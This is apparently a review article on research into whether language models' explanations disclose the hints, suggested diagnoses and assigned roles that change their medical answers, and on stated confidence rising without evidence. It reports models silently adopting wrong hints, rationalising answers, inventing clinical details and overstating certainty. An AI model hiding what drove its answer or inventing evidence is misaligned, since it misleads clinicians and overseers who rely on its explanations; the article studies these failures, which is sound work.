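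A mirage is harder to recognise when an image is present, because the description might come from the picture or from the question. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore looks for signs of mirages in the model's internal activity. Developers have also begun pre-release tests of how models handle missing inputs. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a set of 500 prompts that refer to missing attachments or contain unfilled placeholders.

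## How a suggested answer or assigned role shapes the justification

A reader with the chart can spot the invented D-dimer result in the chest-pain case, but can't tell whether the triage sentence influenced the diagnosis. Researchers test for this kind of influence with hint experiments, which compare a model's answers to the same question with and without a suggested answer.

### The hint experiment

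The researcher first asks the model a question without a hint, then repeats the question with a hint that points to a different answer, changing nothing else. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, although some answers also vary between identical runs. The researcher then checks whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

Suppose the model diagnoses pneumonia when the chest-pain prompt omits the triage sentence and embolism when the prompt includes it. If the second explanation cites only the heart rate and the flight, the model has followed the cue without acknowledging it. If the model diagnoses embolism both times, the experiment can't show whether the triage sentence influenced the answer, because the model gives the suggested diagnosis even without it. The researcher would have to rewrite the sentence so that the team suspects something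 else.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Chen and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* to models trained to write long chains of thought before answering. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, list the kinds of hint researchers have used since. Some prompts contain worked examples whose correct answers all have the same letter. Others mark one option with a symbol, include the answer in a line of metadata, or say that a Stanford professor favours a particular option.

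Researchers usually report three rates. The flip rate is the share of hinted runs in which the answer differs from the model's unhinted answer. Hint adherence is the share of hinted runs in which the model gives the hinted answer, including runs where it would have given that answer without the hint. The acknowledgement rate is the share of explanations that explicitly mention the hint. Some researchers calculate this last rate over all hinted runs and others only over runs in which the answer switched, so figures from different papers aren't always comparable.

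### Wrong hints on medical exam questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for two to four sentences of reasoning followed by the letter of the answer. In the two hinted versions, they added a line below the options that gave one letter as the correct answer, which was true in one version and false in the other.

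| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a correct hint | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Adherence to the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Flip rate with the wrong hint | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Explanations that acknowledged the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Wrong hints lowered accuracy by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude got at least 69 of the 89 questions it had answered correctly without a hint wrong when given one. Variation between runs probably explains little of this drop. Afolabi and colleagues used the same questions in two other experiments with different prompts, and each model's accuracy without a cue stayed within three points of the figure in the table.

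Wrong hints steered the models toward the hinted answer rather than simply confusing them. Every answer from GPT-5 and Claude was either the correct option or the hinted one, and Gemini chose something else only twice. When a model didn't follow the hint, it nearly always answered correctly. The models evidently had the knowledge to answer most of these questions but didn't use it when they followed the hint.

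Ji and colleagues (2025) built MedOmni-45°, a medical benchmark that uses seven kinds of hint. According to Afolabi and colleagues, it gives models separate scores for acknowledging a misleading cue and for resisting it. Ji and colleagues found a consistent trade-off between safety and performance, and no model did well on both.

### When a model mentions the hint

Claude acknowledged the wrong hint in 51 of its 100 explanations. It followed the hint in 41 of those 51 cases and in 39 of the other 49, which is about 80% either way. Afolabi and colleagues infer, probably correctly, that acknowledgement alone doesn't make a model robust.

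The near-identical rates are weaker evidence than they look because of how the researchers counted acknowledgements. Their software searched for phrases such as "the hint suggests", but excluded explanations in which a word like "despite", "although" or "ignoring" came before "hint". It could therefore miss explanations that openly rejected the hint, as well as ones that openly set it against the findings, such as "Although the findings favour A, the hint indicates B". The researchers found no disagreements when they checked a sample by hand, and they describe their acknowledgement rates as lower bounds.

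Claude never mentioned a correct hint, even though correct hints changed its answer on 11 questions. It acknowledged wrong hints more often on questions it answered correctly without a hint. Its unhinted accuracy was 94% on the questions where it acknowledged the wrong hint and 84% on the rest, a difference that could be chance in a sample this small. One possible explanation is that Claude can support a correct answer with plenty of medical reasons, without citing the hint. A wrong answer is harder to defend from the vignette, so the hint may be the best reason available.

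If so, the model is most likely to leave the cue out of its explanation when the suggested answer is plausible, as embolism is in the chest-pain case. A reviewer would see the cue mentioned mainly when it led to an odd answer.

Results on mathematics and logic problems in *Unspoken Hints* are broadly compatible with this. GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash often mentioned a hint given as an equation they had to work out, but tended to adopt a bare answer without mentioning it. They also acknowledged a hint more often when it appealed to their tendency to please the user than when it looked like a leaked answer. The triage sentence is both a bare answer and a colleague's opinion, so it's unclear which of these results would apply to it.

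### Whether following the hint was a mistake

A model that reads "the correct answer is B" has a fairly good reason to answer B, because whoever wrote the question probably has the answer key, and people seldom assert a false answer as fact except as a test. Afolabi and colleagues concede that obeying an explicit hint may be unsurprising in models trained to follow instructions, but they argue that safe clinical reasoning requires a model to appraise all its input critically.

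Their figures allow a rough estimate of how reliable hints must be to improve accuracy overall. Claude scored 100% with correct hints, 20% with wrong ones and 89% with none, so a mixture of correct and wrong hints would raise its score only if more than about 86% of them were correct. The threshold is about 88% for GPT-5 and 86% for Gemini. An answer key is easily that reliable, but a triage team's suspicion of embolism is not, since most patients whom doctors investigate for one turn out not to have it.

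The comparison with triage is loose. "Suspects" is weaker than "correct", so a model may well give it less weight. The threshold would also be lower for cases that the model often gets wrong on its own. Experiments with deliberately false hints can't measure how much a suspicion should count, because that depends on how much more often the team voices it about patients who have a clot than about those who don't.

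Even if the model was right to follow the suggestion, it should have disclosed that it did. A doctor who has both the triage note and the model's diagnosis will tend to treat them as two opinions that agree. If the model adopted the team's suspicion, there is only one opinion, and the doctor can't tell that from an explanation that mentions only the flight.

### What silence about a hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava argue that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove an explanation unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result with three small open models (three to eight billion parameters) on general reasoning questions. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention it, for every model, question set and type of hint. They think this measures whether a model reports a known influence, which is useful but different from faithfulness. Like Jacovi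 and Goldberg, they point out that a short explanation has to leave out most of a model's computation, so one that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false.

On this view, an explanation in the chest-pain case that cites only the flight and the heart rate is merely incomplete if both contributed to the answer alongside the triage sentence, and unfaithful if neither did. The hint experiment can't distinguish these cases because it only checks whether the explanation mentions the triage sentence. The same objection applies to Afolabi and colleagues' prompt, which limited the reasoning to four sentences. Still, "as the triage team suspected" is only five words, so lack of space can't fully explain why a model would leave out the one input that changed its answer.

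Zaman and Srivastava report, among other evidence, that many of the silent chains of thought pass other tests of faithfulness. For one of the three models, at least half of the silent chains they could examine contained a step that mattered to the answer.

Another is a measure they call faithful@k, the chance that at least one of *k* explanations mentions the hint. They drew 128 responses to each question and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. If *n* responses remain and *c* of them mention the hint, then

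faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and the result is averaged over questions. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B with 16 explanations, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata or marked with black squares, it hardly rose at all. Zaman and Srivastava interpret a steep rise as a sign of incompleteness and a flat line as genuine unfaithfulness.

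This interpretation is questionable, because the measure rises with *k* whenever a model mentions the hint some of the time. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one of sixteen explanations would do so 89% of the time. But a doctor normally reads only one explanation, which would omit the hint 87% of the time. Sixteen short explanations are also different from a single longer one, so the measure doesn't directly test whether models omit hints for lack of room. It does show that the same model, given the same hint, sometimes reports it and sometimes doesn't.

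When a hint leads a model to an answer, the usual explanation is rationalisation, in which the model settles on the hinted answer and then writes reasons to cover this up. Alternatively, the hint may make each reasoning step slightly more likely to lean towards the suggested answer, which might be called nudged reasoning. The model may never mention the hint because doing so wouldn't help it reach an answer, and training that rewards correct answers does little to encourage it to list its influences.

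The triage sentence could work this way without making any single sentence of the reasoning look wrong. At each step, the model chooses which finding to discuss next and how to describe it. It can describe an oxygen saturation of 94% as "mildly reduced, which fits an embolism" or "mildly reduced, as in early pneumonia", and both are defensible. In an invented example, the model makes nine independent choices of this kind, and the majority determines the diagnosis. Without the triage sentence, each choice is equally likely to favour either disease, so the model diagnoses embolism half the time. If the triage sentence raises the chance of each choice favouring embolism from 50% to 65%, the model diagnoses embolism 83% of the time. In a real chain of thought, each sentence also affects the next, which would probably strengthen the effect.

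Zaman and Srivastava tested something close to this with causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a hint into a direct part and a part that passes through the written reasoning. Let *x* be the prompt without the hint and *x*ₕ the prompt with it. Let *c* and *c*ₕ be the reasoning the model writes from each, and let *p* be the probability it then gives to the hinted answer. Averaged over questions, the two parts are

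direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

To measure the indirect effect, the researcher takes the reasoning the model wrote when given the hint and pastes it into a prompt without the hint. Invented figures for the chest-pain case illustrate this.

| Prompt | Reasoning pasted in | Probability of embolism |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | Written without the triage sentence | 20% |
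| Record and triage sentence | Written without the triage sentence | 35% |
| Record only | Written with the triage sentence | 60% |

Here the direct effect is 15 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40, so the triage sentence works mainly by changing what the model writes about the patient. If the 35% and the 60% were swapped, the triage sentence would work mainly by bypassing the reasoning.

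In the experiment, Zaman and Srivastava used only reasoning that didn't mention the hint, but that reasoning still affected the models' answers. When the hint was a professor's opinion, its indirect effect, through the reasoning, was above zero for every model and question set, and was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata gave the answer away, and the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was the black squares.

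This is good evidence that the reasoning can influence the answer, but it doesn't rule out rationalisation. If the model had settled on embolism as soon as it read the triage sentence, it might have written a one-sided argument for embolism. Pasting that argument into a clean prompt would also make the model more likely to answer embolism.

A contrary finding would better separate the two accounts. The researcher could add a CT scan showing pneumonia and no clot to the chest-pain record, while keeping the triage sentence. If the sentence only nudges the reasoning, the scan should usually outweigh it. If the sentence has already fixed the answer, the model would have to explain the scan away. Afolabi and colleagues' results seem to fit the second account better, since the models could answer about nine in ten of the questions correctly and still followed most of the wrong hints. Flatly stating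 that an answer is correct seems to do more than nudge the reasoning. Nudging is a more natural explanation for the effect of weaker cues, such as a colleague's suspicion about an ambiguous case.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint from an explanation doesn't show that the stated findings were irrelevant. But omitting the decisive cue is still a serious failure of faithfulness, even when every stated reason influenced the answer. They studied only small models, none trained specifically for long reasoning, and used no medical questions. Their distinction is most useful for deciding what to test next. In the chest-pain case, the next test is whether the flight and the heart rate affected the answer at all.

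### Cues that don't name an answer

Many cues in clinical prompts are less explicit than "the correct answer is B". Afolabi and colleagues tested one by showing the models three worked examples in which the correct option was always B, then asking a question with a different correct option. The models chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. No explanation mentioned the pattern, but this omission is mostly unobjectionable because an explanation needn't mention a cue that had no effect.

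Gemini may be an exception. It answered 97% of questions correctly when the right answer wasn't B, but only 80% when it was. Perhaps seeing three Bs in a row made it less likely to choose a fourth. The researchers treat the cue as having minimal influence, but a measure designed to detect attraction to B would miss avoidance of it.

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, added one sentence to each of 415 clinical scenarios. The sentence gave no new data about the patient but appealed to a familiar source of bias in human judgment, such as authority, common practice or a memorable recent case. Across 15 models, this shifted an average of 81.1% of responses towards the bias. Changing the patient's identity, way of speaking or emotional tone shifted about 24% of responses in each case, so ordinary variation between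 runs can't explain most of the 81%.

That figure is a rate under attack and is weak evidence of how often a stray remark in a real note would change a recommendation, because an automated agent saw each model's original answer and picked the change most likely to shift it. Physicians had also selected many of the scenarios because they tended to expose unequal treatment. Pan and colleagues report in one place that this type of cue was highly effective on MedQA exam questions, and in another that it was ineffective on them. They suggest that models may have learned to ignore such distractions in familiar exam questions, but not in ambiguous cases without a standard answer. They compared only the recommendations, so their results don't show whether the explanations mentioned the added sentence or cited clinical reasons instead.

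A cue can also be a genuine part of the record that the model weighs too heavily. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, conversations between a nurse and a patient in an emergency department. The models assigned one of five urgency levels at several points in each conversation. The researchers scored agreement with the reference levels on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, with large errors lowering the score more than small ones.

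Deleting the first four turns, in which the patient says what is wrong, changed the models' agreement by 0.02 to 0.21 at the first assessment, and some change remained at every later one. Deleting later turns, which contain vital signs and medical history, made almost no difference. In a separate test on 50 conversations, the models and three clinicians could choose when to commit to a level. The clinicians tended to wait for the later turns and all scored at least 0.887, while the best model scored 0.295.

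Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring on the opening complaint, but the complaint's content seems to matter at least as much as when the models read it. Although shuffling the turns affected the scores, moving the complaint to the end of the conversation left agreement at its usual level once the models had read everything. A clinician would presumably also find the task harder without the complaint, so the stronger evidence of a problem is that the models gained so little from the rest of the conversation.

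The models could reconstruct the complaint reasonably well from the remaining turns, so they weren't failing to find the later information. Claude and GPT also identified more warning signs in urgent cases than in mild ones. Yet in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could measure, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation continued, to between about a half and a sixth of its starting value as a geometric mean.

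Srirag and colleagues didn't ask for justifications, but their results suggest that a model could assign a level because of "chest pain" and then justify it by citing a heart rate and oxygen saturation that hadn't affected its choice. A model could rationalise in this way even without an outside suggestion.

### Assigned roles

Developers often begin a prompt by giving the model a professional role, such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such roles in two settings and found noticeably different results.

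In the first setting, ten open models from the Qwen and Gemma families read hospital discharge summaries and assigned the main diagnosis to one of 17 broad disease categories. Accuracy was 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points higher with a specialist role that matched the correct category than with no role, and it stayed close to the no-role level with the wrong specialty. The researchers conclude that models remain coherent under a misleading role and benefit from an appropriate one.

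The gain is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the researchers chose the matching role by looking up the correct answer. Telling a model that it is a cardiologist when the answer is "circulatory system" gives it a milder version of the correct hints in Afolabi and colleagues' experiment. A hospital's cardiology department could legitimately provide the same information, since most of its patients have heart disease, but the model could then do better because the role is useful evidence about the patient, even if its reasoning hasn't improved.

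Assigning the wrong role probably had little effect because the summaries included the section that states the discharge diagnosis, so the models could read the answer there. The chest-pain record has no such section, so a role could have more influence on the answer. The paper's list of options also pairs several categories with the wrong diagnostic codes. For instance, it gives circulatory disease the code range for respiratory disease. If the models saw that list, the accuracy figures are harder to interpret.

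In the second setting, Qwen3.5-27B wrote free-text answers to health conversations about bones, joints and muscles. It answered each one three times: with no role, as a matching specialist and as an unrelated specialist. A senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student compared the answers in pairs without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred answers written with no role to those written as an unrelated specialist by 50 to 20, and to those written as a matching specialist by 41 to 23. The second preference is less certain because it rests on 38 cases and two raters, and the resident alone favoured no role by only 19 to 13.

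The comments help explain why the roles did badly. One request was for a progress note based on a recording from a trauma ward. The model in the matching role supplied a blood pressure, a heart rate of 72 and a normal temperature, although the conversation contained no vital signs. The medical student preferred the answer without a role because it didn't invent exact observations. In another case, an emergency physician asked about cardiac arrests in hospital. The model in the role of a haematologist wrote that it had spent decades in critical care and resuscitation science, although the prompt had given it only a job title.

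The unrelated role also affected which explanations the model considered. For a patient with six months of low back pain and pain spreading to the leg, a rater thought the answer given under this role overemphasised cancer and blood disorders. In a case with daily fevers and a rash, the answer without a role showed the most appropriate caution, according to the comments, while the other two moved towards confirming a diagnosis or starting treatment on too little information.

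Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice and free-text settings differ because, in a multiple-choice task, a role can affect only which option the model chooses. In free text, it can also change the tone, the evidence the model claims to have and the details it invents. A role might therefore make the justification worse without changing the diagnosis.

The comments are too few to establish how often roles cause fabrication. The researchers published no count of invented details for each condition, and the model also invented details when it had no role. They excluded three cases from the results because they asked about specific medical literature that the model couldn't look up. In one of these, the resident found fabricated references in all three answers. The request for a progress note is itself a cue, since such notes normally include vital signs, just as a question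 about a D-dimer implies that somebody measured it. The role may have made the model more likely to invent the missing details.

A matching test on the chest-pain record would omit the triage sentence from the prompt, give the model no role in one set of runs and a lung specialist's role in another, and compare both the explanations and the diagnoses. If "a raised D-dimer" or "in my experience" appeared mainly in the specialist runs, the role would have added apparent evidence and authority, even if the model diagnosed embolism equally often in both sets.

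## How stated confidence can rise without evidence

A cue can change how sure a model sounds without changing its diagnosis or the findings it lists. Without the triage sentence, the model might call pulmonary embolism "possible, perhaps 30%". With the sentence, it might write "80% likely" and cite the same flight and heart rate. Part of that rise could be justified, because a triage team's suspicion is sometimes good evidence. How much is justified depends on which kind of confidence is meant and how far a suggestion should move it.

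### What counts as confidence

Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses in its text, as a percentage or in words such as "very likely". The model generates "80%" as it would any other text, without reading it from an internal measurement. The probability the model assigns to its answer is a separate quantity, which software can record when the model chooses its diagnosis. Agreement across samples is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer, and semantic entropy builds on this measure. For the chest-pain patient, a model could state 80% confidence in "embolism", assign it a probability of 55%, and give that diagnosis in seven runs out of ten.

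Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, compared 27 ways of estimating a model's confidence in a diagnosis. Ten use token probabilities, 13 use agreement across samples and four ask the model how confident it is. Some of the methods that ask the model did better than the rest on two sets of doctor-patient dialogues, but clearly worse on cases from a US licensing exam.

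The measures can also differ widely for the same answers. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave models four-option medical questions from which they had removed the correct option. LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, stated an average confidence of 97%, while the average probability of the option it chose was 28%. The most likely of four options can't have a probability below 25%, so the model had spread its probability almost evenly across them, which a reader couldn't have told from the text alone.

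### Calibration error

When a well-calibrated model states 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

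where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total.

Suppose a model diagnoses 20 patients. It states 90% confidence for ten of them and is right about six, and it states 60% confidence for the other ten and is right about five. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 30 and 10 percentage points. The two groups are the same size, so the calibration error is the average of the gaps, 20 points.

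A low calibration error doesn't make stated confidence informative. The same model was right about 11 of the 20 patients, so if it had stated 55% every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but a doctor would have learned nothing about which diagnoses to doubt. A cue that carries no evidence can even improve calibration. If a model states 70% for diagnoses that are right 80% of the time, adding "be decisive" to every prompt might raise the figure to 80% and remove the error without adding any information about the patients. Calibration is measured over a batch of answers, so it can't show what a cue did to any one of them.

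### How far a suggestion should move confidence

Probability theory gives a rule for individual cases. The odds of a diagnosis are its probability divided by the probability that it is wrong, and new information should change them as follows:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds of the diagnosis before the new information, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how often the information turns up when the diagnosis is true, divided by how often it turns up when the diagnosis is false.

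The figures for the chest-pain case are again invented. The record alone justifies a 30% probability of embolism, or odds of 0.30 / 0.70, about 0.43. Among patients with similar records, the triage team suspects embolism in 60% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. The team's suspicion therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds to about 1.29 and the probability to 56%. Counting patients gives the same result. Of 1,000 such patients, 300 have an embolism. The team suspects it in 180 of them and in 140 of the other 700, so 180 of the 320 suspected cases, or 56%, are real.

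A model that raises its probability of embolism from 30% to 80% has moved from odds of 0.43 to odds of 4, which requires a likelihood ratio of 9.3. The team's suspicion justifies a factor of 3, so the remaining factor of about 3.1 has no evidence behind it. The rise to 80% would be justified if the team suspected embolism in only about 6% of the patients who don't have one.

The comparison has to be among patients with records like this one because the team's suspicion may rest on evidence the model already has. Suppose the team suspected embolism only because of the flight and the heart rate. Across all patients, that suspicion might still be three times as common in those with embolism as in those without it, but it would add little or nothing to this record. A model that multiplied by 3 would be counting the flight and the heart rate twice.

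An evidence-free cue has a likelihood ratio of 1. If hospital software printed "consider pulmonary embolism" on every chest-pain prompt, the line would appear as often for patients without a clot as for those with one, so a model that estimated a 30% chance of embolism without the line should give the same estimate with it. The model may have no way of knowing that the line is automatic, so raising the estimate would be an understandable mistake, but the doctor would still be reading a number inflated by a template.

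The model can also supply such a cue itself. If a real D-dimer result doubled the odds of embolism, it would raise the probability from 30% to 46%. But when the model generates "a raised D-dimer" without a test result and then reasons from it, it might have generated that phrase whatever the patient's true level, so any resulting rise in its stated confidence is unjustified.

If the doctor instead reports that the triage team doesn't suspect embolism, the probability should fall, in this example to 18% (120 of 680 patients). A model that raises its confidence when the team agrees but doesn't lower it when the team disagrees will be overconfident on average, even if each increase is the right size.

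This calculation concerns the change in a model's confidence, not its level. A model that states 60% for embolism without the triage sentence and 80% with it has multiplied the odds by 2.7, slightly less than the sentence justifies. Both figures are too high, but the sentence did not cause the excess. Showing that a cue raised confidence therefore requires two runs on an otherwise unchanged record, one with the cue and one without. A single run can show only that confidence was high or poorly calibrated.

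The calculation also follows one diagnosis throughout. Suppose the model answers "pneumonia, 80%" without the sentence and "embolism, 80%" with it. Assuming the patient has only one of the two, confidence in embolism has risen from no more than 20% to 80%. An experimenter who recorded the model's confidence in whatever it answered would find no effect. Missing the effect this way is a real risk with strong cues, since the models in the hint experiments usually switched to the suggested answer.

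### The same answer from the model or the user

The clearest demonstration of a cue raising confidence uses general-knowledge questions. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models multiple-choice questions, each with an answer, and asked how confident they were that the answer was correct. The answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply in one version and in the user's message in the other. They did this for all four options of every question, so a quarter of the answers were correct in each version.

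Models were more confident in answers attributed to themselves. The percentages they stated were 18.1 points higher on average. The average difference was 26.8 points when models chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers, and 15.8 points when the researchers asked whether the answer was true and measured the probability of the word "true". The gap varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 for Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model tested, it was 11.2 points for percentages and 22.2 for phrases. The gap also appeared, though it was usually smaller, on arithmetic problems, questions about common misconceptions and questions without listed options.

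The prompts differed in more than the speaker. One asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and their opening lines also differed, so some of the gap may come from the wording. Either way, the difference between the versions by design carried no information about which answers were correct, so its likelihood ratio was 1.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence reflects an assumption that it would only have given an answer it was sure of. That assumption has some merit in ordinary use. The six models chose the correct option for 58% to 83% of these questions, so a model's choice is decent evidence that the answer is right. The assumption fails when someone else supplied the answer and presented it as the model's own, and it may also fail when a cue led the model to the answer.

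They also recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is in it. On average, this lowered calibration error by 17.9 points when models stated confidence as percentages and by 26.1 when they used phrases, almost exactly as much as it lowered confidence. This suggests the models mainly became less confident in every answer, rather than better at recognising correct ones. Since three-quarters of the answers they rated were wrong, almost any drop in confidence would have reduced the error. The correction is still useful because it brought the model's total confidence in a question's four options closer to the 100% it should be, from between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, to between 135% and 243%.

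The direction of the effect is perhaps surprising, because models tend to agree with users. But the user in this experiment presented an answer without claiming to believe it, so the result doesn't show what happens when a triage team voices a suspicion.

### Where the high figures come from

Much of a model's overconfidence is present before a prompt introduces any cue. Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to follow instructions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities and found that this further training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but also raised calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the question in chat format added another 2.7 points of calibration error.

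In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked inside two three-billion-parameter models for the source of high stated confidence. Each model answered factual questions and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers edited the transcript to make it appear that the model had answered correctly. They selected the cases in which this edit sharply lowered the model's confidence and traced the internal connections responsible for the difference. Cutting the 3,000 most influential connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the models' internal preference for high confidence ratings over low ones.

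They then tried other edits on one of the models. In their example, they replaced the model's wrong answer for a man's occupation, "architect", with "politician" (correct), "priest" (wrong but plausible) or "board game" (absurd). Across the selected cases, all three kinds of replacement lowered the preference for high figures by similar amounts. The model's confidence in these cases evidently depended on whether the answer was the one it had settled on, and correctness made little difference.

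This finding may not generalise far, because Zhao and colleagues set aside the cases in which the correct answer raised the model's confidence. They found largely different components involved in those cases, so the models weren't always insensitive to the truth. Damping the components identified in the cases they kept improved calibration, by a large margin on two of the three question sets. But as with a constant 55% confidence, better calibration alone doesn't show that a model judges individual answers better.

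Neither experiment included a suggestion from a colleague, but together they make one route for priming plausible. The triage sentence could make the model more likely to write "pulmonary embolism", and the model could then state a high percentage because that is now its own answer. One could check for this by starting each run with the diagnosis already written and asking for a percentage with and without the triage sentence. If the percentage hardly changed, the sentence would be raising confidence mainly through the choice of diagnosis.

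### Confidence on medical questions

In their main experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues asked five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and varied a note in the prompt. The mildest version said that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest said that the information might be insufficient to diagnose with certainty and asked for a cautious answer. In a separate experiment, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

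| Model | Accuracy, no note → strongest note | Stated confidence, no note → strongest note | Chose "insufficient information" | Stated confidence with the correct option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | 80.9% → 79.8% | 19.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 90.9% → 89.5% | 38.2% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 90.1% → 86.0% | 36.8% | 87.1% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 90.8% → 89.5% | 15.6% | 97.0% |
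| Mistral-7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 98.7% → 97.1% | 23.8% | 99.8% |

The researchers treat the steady confidence under the notes as a failure to register uncertainty, but the likelihood-ratio rule suggests a more lenient reading. The researchers added the same note to every question and removed nothing, and accuracy barely changed, although they describe it as falling in their abstract. Confidence therefore didn't need to fall either, except to correct the overconfidence that most of the models already had. The notes did reduce that overconfidence a little. The share of GPT-4o-mini's answers that were both wrong and highly confident fell from 24.8% to 16.2%, and GPT-4o's fell from 18.0% to 13.0%.

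The more serious problem is that average confidence exceeded accuracy in four of the five models, all except GPT-5, the newest. Mistral was right half the time but stated nearly 99% confidence.

Removing the correct option is a harsher test, but it leaves the description of the patient complete. A model that works out the diagnosis and can't find it in the list doesn't lack information, so "insufficient information" isn't obviously the correct choice, and some of the low figures in the fourth column may reflect that. High confidence in one of the remaining options is harder to defend. LLaMA's and Mistral's average confidence was higher with the correct option removed than with it present, though the two experiments used different prompts. GPT-5 seldom chose "insufficient information", but its confidence was about 12 points lower than on the intact questions, which gave some warning. Only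 about a quarter of its wrong answers came with high confidence, compared with about two-thirds of GPT-4o's.

In *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks*, Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked open models medical exam questions in Arabic and in machine-translated English. Higher stated confidence went with lower accuracy, with correlations of −0.56 in Arabic and −0.50 in English.

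The researchers' main text doesn't specify what they correlated, and how alarming the result is depends on that. If each data point is a model, the result means that less accurate models had higher stated confidence. The table above shows the same pattern. Across its five models, accuracy and stated confidence without a note have a correlation of −0.87, mostly because Mistral had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence. This is a reason not to compare models by their stated confidence. It doesn't show that any one model is less reliable when its stated confidence is 95% than when it is 80%, which is what a doctor using a single model would want to know.

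A better test of missing information would withhold parts of the patient's history. The benchmark by Ren and colleagues does this by revealing 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and then 100% of each of 583 cases. The model makes a diagnosis at every stage, and the researchers check whether confidence and accuracy rise together. They point out that a diagnosis can fit everything the patient has said and still rest on too little evidence. A heart rate of 104 is about as likely with pneumonia as with embolism, so its likelihood ratio between the two is close to 1. An explanation that lists several such findings looks well supported even though they hardly favour one diagnosis over the other. The researchers' own method therefore marks which typical features of the disease are present, missing or contradicted before it computes a confidence score.

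These three studies used medical material and give good reason to distrust a stated confidence of 80%, but none of their main experiments added a suggested diagnosis to an unchanged record. The idea that a colleague's suspicion would push a clinical model from 30% to 80% is therefore an inference from the general-knowledge experiments and from the models' readiness to adopt suggested answers.

### Evidence against a general effect

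Some cues have little effect on stated confidence. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the logic of online comments and rate their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 5. Each comment either had no label or was labelled as written by a human, an AI or both. The labels had no significant overall effect on the models' confidence. The only exceptions were two small differences for Gemini on comments without a fallacy.

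This is evidence that not every irrelevant detail changes a model's confidence. It has less bearing on the triage sentence, because a label naming the author doesn't suggest a verdict. The models' average ratings were also already about 4.0 to 4.7 out of 5, which left little room for a rise.

The human participants in the same study rated fallacious comments as more logical when the label named a human author, at 3.35 out of 5 compared with 2.40 without a label. Their confidence was about equally high under every label, so tracking confidence alone would not have revealed the bias.

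*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of counterevidence. It shows that a model's confidence can predict what it does, which we wouldn't expect if confidence were only a manner of speaking. The researchers asked models 1,000 general-knowledge questions with four options, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline. They calculated GPT-4o's confidence in the first round from token probabilities and found that it predicted whether the model would decline in the second. An extra 10 points of confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points. Stated confidence also helped to predict declining in all four models, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence can therefore be inflated and still carry some information.

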